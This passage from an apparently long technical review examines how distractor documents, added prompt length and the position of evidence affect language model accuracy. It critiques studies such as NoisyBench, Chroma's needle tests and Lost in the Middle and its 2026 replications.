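For gpt-5-mini, on-topic documents lowered accuracy by 3.0 points more than random ones with two documents and by 4.1 points more with four. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. For the other two models, the gap reverses between two documents and four. One point is fewer than three questions, so most of these differences are too small to interpret.

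Even four long documents on the right topic lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points compared with the source alone. This fits the low scores that Amiraz and colleagues found for passages on a related topic. Random documents lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, and Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) reported that they can help.

### NoisyBench and its average

The largest drops are on NoisyBench, the test set in *Lost in the Noise*. It draws on eleven existing datasets that cover questions with retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (here, questions about social bias and a model's own nature) and tool use. Each of its 2,766 questions has four versions: a clean one, one with random documents, one with random chat history and one with hard distractors, which are meant to look relevant but be useless. The team tested seven reasoning models and reported that average scores fell by 7.6% to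 80.6%.

These percentages are relative, so a fall from 50 to 40 counts as 20%. They also depend on an unusual average. The team combined the eleven scores $x_1, \ldots, x_{11}$ with the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{11}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{x_{11}}}$$

which gives low scores far more weight than an ordinary mean does. For just two scores, 90 and 10, the ordinary mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 18.

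The 80.6% fall was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose harmonic mean went from 32.4 without noise to 6.3 with hard distractors. Most of the fall comes from one tool-use dataset, in which the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop. Its score there fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The denominator of the harmonic mean is the sum of 1/score across the datasets, and this dataset contributes 1/0.8 = 1.25 of the total of 1.74, or 72%. If the model had scored 1.6 there, the overall fall would have been about 70%.

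The ordinary mean of the same scores fell by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. Scores near zero are also more likely on the tool-use datasets, because their metric gives credit only when all of several attempts succeed, while the metric for the other datasets gives credit when any attempt succeeds.

The next table compares the two averages for all seven models. Each cell gives the published fall in percent, followed by the fall in the ordinary mean of the same eleven scores.

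| Model | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0 / 7.5 | 19.6 / 16.1 | 38.3 / 28.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.6 / 8.2 | 19.3 / 17.1 | 35.4 / 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3 / 15.2 | 17.9 / 13.2 | 34.2 / 24.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1 / 13.0 | 23.8 / 19.0 | 30.3 / 20.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6 / 21.9 | 20.4 / 18.0 | 43.9 / 35.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2 / 14.3 | 16.1 / 15.4 | 40.5 / 36.3 |
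| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2 / 25.4 | 29.2 / 23.3 | 80.6 / 44.7 |

Hard distractors lowered accuracy the most for every model under either average. With the ordinary mean, they lowered it by 21% to 45%, compared with 8% to 25% for random documents and 13% to 23% for chat history. Of the two kinds of unrelated text, chat history was worse for four of the models and random documents for the other three.

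Averages also hide large differences between datasets and between models. With hard distractors, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where each question requires several documents, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA, another dataset with retrieved documents. On competition mathematics, random documents lowered its accuracy slightly more than hard distractors did. Hard distractors lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on MultihopRAG by less than 5 points, compared with 51 for Gemini.

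The clean version of each question is also much shorter than the others, since the added text exceeds 12,000 tokens for most datasets, so the losses from random documents could come partly from length. Length is less likely to explain the extra harm from hard distractors. In a separate test, the team mixed several kinds of noise while holding total length constant, and the mixtures with hard distractors did more harm than the one without them.

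### Do the hard distractors give false answers?

A drop in accuracy shows that a model failed to ignore noise only if the added text leaves the correct answer unchanged. NoisyBench tried to ensure this. For the datasets that needed new distractors, it prompted Gemini-2.5-Pro to write a long document on the question's topic without making a different answer correct. It then had a language model check every distractor twice and discarded those that failed, which removed 2.7% of the examples.

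The instructions for these checks don't quite match the instructions for writing the distractors. They describe a distractor as an "incorrect option" of the same type as the correct answer, such as a wrong date when the answer is a date, and ask whether it is factually false. A document that asserts a wrong answer could pass such a check more easily than a harmless one. For the datasets with retrieved documents, the team used the distractors that came with them. One of these includes a web comment that wrongly says Taylor Swift has the most Grammys for Album of the Year, with four. Further down, the same text gives what appears to be the correct answer, the sound engineer Serban Ghenea, with five.

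An example from the social bias questions raises more doubt. Two parents, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar, refuse to sign a permission slip, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. From this text alone, the correct answer is that there is not enough information. With the distractor in the prompt, the model chose Noor, citing a story in the supplied documents in which she listens to Omar, apparently her husband, and accepts his view.

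If the documents do contain that story, the model used the text it was given, and scoring its answer as an error is questionable. In its reasoning on the clean version, the model also refers to an instruction under which each document is an argument for one of the options. On this dataset, DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 93.0 to 33.7 with hard distractors, the largest drop in points in the study. It is unclear how much of that drop comes from a failure to ignore noise.

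### Near-copies of the evidence

Chroma wrote its distractors by hand, which makes them easier to judge. The experiment on the best writing advice from a college classmate follows the general design of Chroma's report, which covers 18 models. For each combination of needle and haystack, Chroma tested every model at eight prompt lengths, with the needle in eleven positions. It first checked that the haystack didn't already answer the question. It also chose a needle worded much like the question, because models generally found such needles even in long prompts.

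It then tested the needle alone, with one distractor at a random place, and with all four distractors. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. One of the distractors lowered accuracy more than the others, two appeared most often in the wrong answers, and these differences grew as the prompts got longer. When they failed, some models tended to guess and others to abstain.

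Chroma shows the sizes of these drops in charts without giving the numbers, so they are hard to compare with other results. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable. But it published its code, and none of its four distractors correctly answers the question.

The surrounding text may also affect accuracy. When the haystack consisted of Paul Graham's essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, which resembled the essays. When it consisted of research papers, models found both kinds about equally well. Chroma tested only two topics and draws no general conclusion.

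Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, tried to isolate resemblance more strictly. Each of their prompts holds 300 short records and about 20,000 tokens, and exactly one record answers the question. For the question of what Stannis Baratheon's castle is (Dragonstone, in the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire*), the other 299 records could be:

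- notes on unrelated objects;
- facts from the same fictional world that aren't about castles;
- records in exactly the same format about clearly different characters, each with a castle;
- records in the same format about characters who share the surname, such as Robert and Renly Baratheon.

Similar names do not seem to be the problem, since both models scored higher with shared surnames than with clearly different names in the same format. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% with shared surnames and 88.9% with different names, and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3% and 96.7%. Both models scored 100% with the other two kinds of record.

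Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name still identifies the right record when surnames match. But a completely different name should identify it at least as well, so this doesn't explain why the different names lowered accuracy more.

The surprising order may be chance. Many calls to Claude failed, leaving 36 valid answers in the condition with different names, of which four were wrong. GPT-4.1 made two errors out of 60 with different names and one out of 60 with shared surnames. Claude's drop compared with unrelated notes is the only statistically significant result, and the team didn't directly test the difference between the two kinds of name. The models may also know the castles of famous characters from memory, and the team ran no closed-book test to rule that out. The experiment does show that a prompt full of records in the same format can be harder than an equally long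 prompt of unrelated notes, at least for Claude.

A smaller test by the same team has a more basic problem. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 50 other sentences and replaced some of these with near-copies that differed only in the number. If one sentence says that the code is 4821 and another says that it is 7390, nothing in the prompt shows which is right. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell steeply as near-copies were added, but guessing among the available codes would produce much the same curve:

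| Near-copies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Expected from guessing (%) | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Each accuracy figure comes from only 15 trials, so the two rows agree about as closely as one could expect. When the near-copies carried a different label, such as "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100%. The model could evidently tell similar sentences apart as long as the question gave it a way to.

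Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with five small open models. They kept the number of distractors fixed and made them more similar to the task. Accuracy fell on math problems when the distractors covered the same topic but required a different operation. It fell much more on analogies, where the model had to infer a rule from examples and the distractors were examples of a different rule. It did not fall on questions that required following a chain of facts, where the names in the question identify the right chain however similar the others look.

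Text that resembles the evidence can even be harmless if it still contains the right answer. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) tests prompts in which one document has been changed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a conflicting document lowered accuracy from 35.1% to 22.8%. These percentages match 20 and 13 correct answers out of 57, so the test may have been very small. Documents that negated the correct statement often did less harm, probably because they still named the correct answer, which the model could repeat.

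### Noise without evidence, and newer models

When a search finds nothing useful, the model has to rely on its memory, and noise can disrupt that too, as it did slightly in the nanochat test. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a model from November 2026, reports a test of this in which the model sees four sample questions with answers and then a factual question. In one version, documents accompany all five questions, but those for the last one don't contain its answer.

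These documents lowered the model's scores by 30 to 40% compared with the version without documents. Extra training on long texts had already improved its results on standard long-prompt benchmarks, so those results did not reveal the problem. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%.

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested recent decision models, which receive a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Users can add labeled examples to help the model. When 30% of the available examples had a wrong but plausible label, a model called Jev lost 7.0 points, and six others, including one built on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, lost 12.6 points on average. Unrelated questions in the same request changed Jev's accuracy by less than 2 points.

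Wrong labels are false evidence rather than irrelevant text, so these losses aren't directly comparable with the effect of a distracting document. On new test questions, all six other models lost more accuracy when the wrong labels all pointed to the same rival option than when they were spread over several options.

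## Does a longer prompt hurt even when nothing in it distracts?

Part of the drop in accuracy in a noise test may come from the added length. If so, removing the misleading passages from a long prompt won't fully restore accuracy unless the prompt also gets much shorter. One way to test this is to keep the length fixed and vary how closely the other passages resemble an answer.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, using prompts of 20 short passages, about 1,500 tokens in all. Phi-2, a small open model, gave the exact answer to 52.5% of the questions with the gold passage alone. Adding the 19 wrong passages that a search program ranked highest lowered this to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of the 19 with passages from far down the ranking raised it to 30.5%, recovering 6 of the 28 lost points. The other 22 could come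 from the length of the prompt or from the four high-ranking passages that remained.

Those four passages may matter a lot. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of distractors in 128,000-token prompts. In one setting, the first tenth of the distractors caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy. They then shortened such prompts in two ways. One series kept about 26,000 tokens of distractors and removed random documents until the prompt shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens. The other kept the random documents and removed distractors at the same pace. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing distractors worked better only in the last step, down to 27,000 tokens, when almost no distractors were left.

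Shortening a very long prompt helped these two models even when all the distractors stayed. This doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a random document might distract a little too.

### Evidence that a model can recite but not use

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove all distraction. Their prompts give the evidence, then filler, then the question. In the simplest task, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. The other tasks come from standard tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). The first filler was Paul Graham's essays.

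A model might fail here because it can't find the evidence. To check for this, Du and colleagues had the models copy out the evidence and the question in a separate run. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as with no filler. Yet its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the model lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

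The check worked less well in other cases. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell by 12.3 points and its rate of exact copies fell by 10.1. On MMLU, Mistral-7B's rate of exact copies fell by 28.9 points, more than its accuracy did. A copy with one wrong character counts as a failure, so these figures probably overstate how often the models missed the evidence. But a model that finds the evidence when told to copy it may still overlook it when told to solve a problem.

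MMLU is also an odd test of evidence use, because the only evidence it provides is the text of the question. The filler separates the question from the answer options, and the model must rely on knowledge from memory to choose between them. The drop on MMLU therefore shows that the model had trouble connecting the two parts of a question in a long prompt, which is different from failing to use a document. The task with 50 variables tests evidence use more directly, since a model can't know their values in advance.

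To reduce distraction, Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with whitespace. Next they masked the filler, blocking all attention to it. In another test, they put the whitespace before the evidence so that the question came right after the evidence. The table shows how many points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model | Task | Score without filler (%) | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace first, evidence next to question |
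|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 variables | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 variables | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
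| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral-7B | HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Essays did the most harm in six of the eight rows, so their content seems to matter, but the losses never disappeared. Du and colleagues conclude that a prompt's length alone hurts performance, even when the model can find the evidence and nothing distracts it.

Distance seems to explain part of the loss. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced the loss caused by whitespace in seven of the eight rows, in some by more than half. The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Without any filler, Mistral scored 70.6% on GSM8K in one set of runs and 64.5% in another.

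### What masking rules out

The case for length alone rests heavily on the masked prompts. A transformer gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into attention weights. If the evidence has the score $s^*$ and the other tokens have the scores $s_j$, the weight on the evidence is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Every filler token adds a term to the sum that normalizes attention, which reduces the weight on the evidence. Masking removes these terms, so the filler no longer takes weight from the evidence this way. But in these models an attention score also depends on the distance between two tokens, and masked tokens still count towards that distance.

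In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026; not the Liu who wrote *Lost in the Middle*) deleted the filler and raised the position numbers of everything after it by the number of tokens deleted. Liu confirmed on a Llama model that this is equivalent to masking the filler. A masked prompt is therefore equivalent to a short prompt with a gap of up to 30,000 in its position numbers. Models don't see such gaps in training, so a model might fail because of the gap and still handle 30,000 tokens of real text well.

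Liu tested this with a lookup task in which a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" appears at a random depth in the prompt, surrounded by random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of this filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B still found the code in 96 to 99% of trials. When Liu masked the same filler, the model found the code in only 48 to 54%.

This undermines masking as a test of length, at least for lookup. Liu also repeated the masked version of MMLU with two other models, which lost between 11 and 18 points at 30,000 tokens, so the original result is reproducible. What it means is less clear. Liu has only one comparison with visible filler on MMLU, for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4,096 tokens:

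| Filler on MMLU | None | Neutral text | Masked | Whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 59.1 | 57.5 | 53.9 | 36.0 |

Neutral text lowered the score by less than 2 points, while whitespace lowered it by 23. Thousands of blank tokens evidently harm some models, even though Du and colleagues chose whitespace as the least distracting filler. This also weakens their last test, which put whitespace in front of the evidence. Neither study tried the cleanest arrangement for a long prompt, which would be ordinary prose, then the evidence, then a question that requires some reasoning.

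The other half of Liu's title has weaker support. Filler sentences in the same format as the evidence reduced accuracy to between 11 and 21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more, but all of those prompts contained at least one sentence that gave the same river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, accuracy was 97 to 100%. As in the secret-code test by Ghaffari and colleagues, the model mostly failed where the question had no single answer.

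Even a small model can do plain lookup almost as well with tens of thousands of neutral tokens added to its prompt. Length could still hurt performance on tasks that require reasoning, as Liu accepts.

### Larger models and a remedy

Du and colleagues also ran the whitespace test on three commercial models, with mixed results. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added up the variables without error. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, and gained 6.2 on GSM8K.

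The third model, from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the paper's text, Claude 3.5 in its table), lost about 5 or 6 points on three of the tasks and 67.6 points on MMLU. Its MMLU score fell to 14.6%, well below what guessing would achieve, so it probably often gave something other than one of the four options. Its scores on the variables task match its HumanEval scores at every length, which looks like a misprint. These models were not given the copying check because they sometimes refused to recite a long input, so it is unknown whether they could still find the evidence.

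If length is the problem, shortening the prompt should help. Du and colleagues have the model copy out the relevant parts of the long prompt, then give it a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so some of the benefit is unrelated to length.

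The gains were much smaller for GPT-4o. Du and colleagues tested it on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a standard long-prompt benchmark, in which the relevant documents are mixed with others. The largest gain was 4.0 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% on the harder task at 32,000 tokens. On the easier task, GPT-4o gained 1.8 points at 4,000 tokens and nothing at 128,000. If the method reduces the harm caused by length, it should help most with the longest prompts, although copying the right documents is also harder there. The second prompt also leaves out the misleading documents, so the gains could come from less distraction rather than from the shorter prompt.

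The method works only if the model copies the right text in the first step. Du and colleagues left the two open models out of the RULER test because the models failed at this step so often that the method lowered their scores.

### When the question and the evidence share little meaning

Length may also do more harm when the evidence is hard to recognize. Chroma tested this with one question for each of its two haystacks. For the research papers, it asked which fast reranker (a program that reorders search results) is preferred for scientific domains. Each question had eight needles that all answered it but varied in how closely their wording matched the question.

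Chroma measured closeness with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and averaged the results of five embedding models. Identical texts score 1 on this scale. The needles scored from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers.

In short prompts, the better models did well even with the needles least similar to the question, so those needle-question pairs were not too difficult in themselves. As the prompts grew around the same needles, accuracy fell sooner for the less similar half than for the more similar half. Chroma concludes that input length is the main cause of the decline.

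The filler makes that conclusion less certain. Chroma wrote its needles to blend in with the haystack of essays, so a longer haystack also contains more sentences about writing, the needles' topic. More of those sentences then resemble the question about as closely as a vaguely worded needle does. The experiment shows convincingly that length and vague wording are worse together, but the cause could be the growing number of similar sentences rather than length itself.

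### A sweep over length and position

Xia found the steepest decline, using the four-condition protocol on 3,200 artificial questions. The questions covered four prompt lengths, ten evidence positions, and several types of reasoning and levels of distraction. The table gives the recovered share, the fraction of the gain from isolated evidence that the model keeps when given the full prompt.

| Model | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
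|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.301 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.618 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.307 | 0.157 |

When given three retrieved chunks instead of the full prompt, the two Qwen models recovered nearly everything at every prompt length, and Gemma recovered about 0.84. The models could therefore use the evidence once retrieval had found it. With the full prompt at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B recovered nothing when the evidence was in the first 80% of the prompt, about half when it was in the next 10%, and everything when it was in the last 10%.

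These numbers are suspiciously regular. From 8,000 tokens upwards, the recovered share halves each time the prompt length doubles, and the share multiplied by the length is between 4,000 and 5,500 tokens for every model. The same figures would result if the software had cut off the beginning of each prompt and passed on only about the last 5,000 tokens. However, Xia set the context window to 32,768 tokens and left the longest prompts out of the main comparison in case they were cut off.

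The models may really have failed in this pattern, but then three models from two developers would have to share almost the same limit, and Liu's much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B reliably found a sentence anywhere in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. If the prompts were cut short, the low recovery on artificial questions in Xia's main comparison would also be in doubt, since that comparison included prompts of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Even if the prompts were complete, the sweep mixes prompts with and without distractors, so it can't show the effect of length alone.

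### Models from 2026

Most of the models above date from 2023 to 2025, and longer prompts seem to hurt newer models less. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, removed up to three quarters of the prompt in several benchmarks while keeping everything needed for the answer. Cutting out the middle without checking its contents usually removes evidence too, which makes the shorter prompt look worse.

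One of the benchmarks, BABILong, hides simple statements about people, rooms and objects in text from books. Cutting its prompts to a quarter of their length raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.6% to 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 32.5% to 42.9%. The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed, staying at about 73% and 94%. On GraphWalks, where the model has to trace connections through a long list, none of the four models' scores changed by more than chance would explain.

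Arjmandi attributes the flat scores of the two strongest models to a ceiling effect. That fits GPT-5.5, but Opus had plenty of room to improve on the BABILong task that requires two facts. It scored 90% on that task without any book text, 35 to 40% in prompts of 32,000 tokens, and 35% when those prompts were cut to a quarter of their length. On the task that requires one fact, it scored at least 95% at the full length.

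A strong 2026 model may still lose a lot of accuracy when it has to combine facts across a long text. The drop could begin early, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, which had most of its loss on MMLU within the first 7,500 tokens of essays. However, each of these figures for Opus comes from only 20 questions, and the book text could be distracting as well as long.

*VeriWorld* (2026) has a cleaner but much smaller test, in which models place objects in a 3D environment. For each of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding 750 words of irrelevant prose changed the result of at most one of about 20 attempts. Repetitive filler of the same length cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 100% to 35% but hardly changed the results of the other eight. Strange filler can apparently lower a recent model's performance too, much as whitespace did with the older models.

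Some broader comparisons show larger losses. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B lost 27.7 points at the longer length, and GLM 4.6 lost 7.45. But adding documents also adds material that a model can confuse with the answer. The long random documents in *MUDDLE* did less harm.

None of these studies covers a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, and none puts long stretches of ordinary prose before evidence that is right next to a reasoning question. So it is unknown whether length alone still harms the strongest models.

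## How much does the position of the evidence matter?

To test whether the position of the evidence matters, researchers keep the prompt length fixed and move only the gold document between the beginning, middle and end. They then plot the accuracy at each position. A model that uses evidence equally well everywhere produces a flat line.

Three numbers describe the curve. If $A_p$ is the accuracy with the gold document in position $p$ out of $K$, then

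$$\text{primacy} = A_1 - A_{\text{middle}} \qquad \text{recency} = A_K - A_{\text{middle}} \qquad \text{gap} = \max_p A_p - \min_p A_p$$

Primacy is the advantage of evidence at the start of a prompt over evidence in the middle, and recency is the same advantage for evidence at the end. The terms come from psychology, where they describe people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a memorized list best.

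### The experiment of 2023

Liu and colleagues ran this experiment with 2,655 of their Google questions and prompts of 10, 20 or 30 passages. In the 20-passage prompts, they put the gold document in five positions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of their six models. It omits the versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 with larger context windows.

| Model | Closed-book | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold only |
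|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the clearest U-shaped curve, with a primacy of 22.0 points and a recency of 9.4 points. When the gold document was in tenth place, the model scored 2.3 points lower than with no documents.

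Position had less effect on the other models. LongChat-13B, a small open model, did much better with the evidence at the start but gained nothing from having it at the end. For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, the gap between the best and worst positions was only 4.2 and 4.5 points. Models therefore already differed widely in 2023, and only some showed the drop of about 20 points.

Adding documents lowered accuracy most when the evidence was in the middle. When the gold document came first, the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window scored 76.9% with 10 documents and 73.4% with 30. When the gold document was near the middle, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 50.9%. The larger window didn't help, since with 20 documents this version scored within 0.3 points of the one with the smaller window at every position.

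Liu and colleagues also tried to rule out some simple explanations. A model might find it hard to tell the gold document from similar ones, so they replaced the distractors with random documents. Every model became more accurate, but still did worse when the evidence was in the middle. When they shuffled the distractors and told the model so, accuracy was slightly lower with the evidence at the very start and slightly higher with it in the middle or at the end, but the U-shaped curve remained. GPT-4, tested on 500 questions, was more accurate than the other models but showed the same curve. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, later found position effects in questions that require several documents, again with models from that period.

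In another test, the prompt was a list of paired random strings, and the model had to return the string paired with a given one. The model can't answer from memory, and there is no text to understand. With 300 pairs, Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but the accuracy of the larger-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the correct pair was in the worst position. Position can evidently affect plain lookup as well as question answering.

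### Smaller gaps in 2026

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026 with eight newer models, four languages and 500 questions per language. They kept the 20 documents and the five positions. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions when the models ran without reasoning mode.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
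| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

All of the gaps are much smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points, though most of the models still did slightly better with the evidence at the beginning or end. The average gap is larger in Arabic and Spanish (4.6 points each) than in English (3.1).

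Li and colleagues conclude that position bias shrinks as models grow. That trend comes mostly from the smallest model and GPT-5.2. The six models in between average 3.2 to 4.1 points in no clear order, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has the same average as Qwen3-8B. Some of these differences are probably noise. The highest and lowest of five scores will differ by chance even in a model with no bias, and 2 points is only ten questions out of 500.

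It is also unclear how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from the models. Li and colleagues used different questions and filled the prompts with random passages, which are easier to ignore than the high-ranking distractors in the main 2023 experiment. But the 2023 models' curves stayed U-shaped even with random documents, so the difference in filler probably doesn't explain the whole change.

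Training on longer texts may have made position matter less. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows one model, Hunyuan-A13B, through such training. At first, with prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the correct answer an especially low probability when the needle was between 30% and 80% of the way through the prompt. This weakness shrank considerably as training went on.

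Position still matters more on some other tasks. *BERAG* (2026) uses 256 questions about images, with 20 documents in the prompt, and repeats the same questions with the gold document at every position. Qwen3-VL, a recent model that processes images and text, did much better when the gold document was among the first four. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* tests five models on fact-checking with prompts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and reports that accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt.

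### Longer prompts

Twenty short passages come to about 2,900 tokens. That filled nearly three quarters of the original GPT-3.5-Turbo's window, but it fills only 0.3% of a million-token window. A small gap with 20 documents is therefore weak evidence that the gap would also be small in a prompt that fills a modern window.

The curve may have a different shape in long prompts. *HELMET* (2024) placed the evidence at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with evidence near the end, and in long prompts they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the U shape fades once a prompt fills more than half of the context window, and accuracy then depends mainly on how close the evidence is to the end.

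GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't fit that rule well. The 20-document prompt filled nearly three quarters of the smaller version's context window and less than a fifth of the larger version's, yet the two versions had almost identical curves. The share of the advertised window that a prompt fills may matter less than the length the model has learned to handle.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 2026 models at lengths of up to 64,000 tokens in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They moved an entire school mathematics problem from the end of the prompt to the middle, so this tests position but not strictly evidence use. The filler was other problems, either with worked solutions or without any. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved to the middle.

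| Model | Solved problems, 8K tokens | Solved, 32K | Solved, 64K | Unsolved problems, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 | −32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −20 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 | −56 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −76 |

The first four rows show the newer models. With solved problems as filler, three of them did about equally well in both positions, even at 64,000 tokens. With unsolved problems as filler, all four lost at least 20 points at only 8,000 tokens. Each score comes from 50 problems, so a change of a few points could be chance, but these drops are too large for that.

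The filler probably matters so much because a model can mistake another problem for the one it should solve. When the problem was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When the team added a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, every model came within 4 points of its normal accuracy. The models could solve the problem but often didn't identify it as their task. This confusion is much less likely when someone asks a question about a document and puts the question last.

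Position curves at 100,000 tokens or more are missing for the newest models. Zhang and colleagues searched the main results tables released with four flagship models of 2026 (the first four in the table above) for seven families of long-prompt tests, including the needle-in-a-haystack test, and found none. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) note in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the report on Kimi K3, a newer model with a million-token window, gives benchmark scores at that length but not the diagnostics that would show how accuracy varies with position. Their own experiments use models of only about a million parameters.

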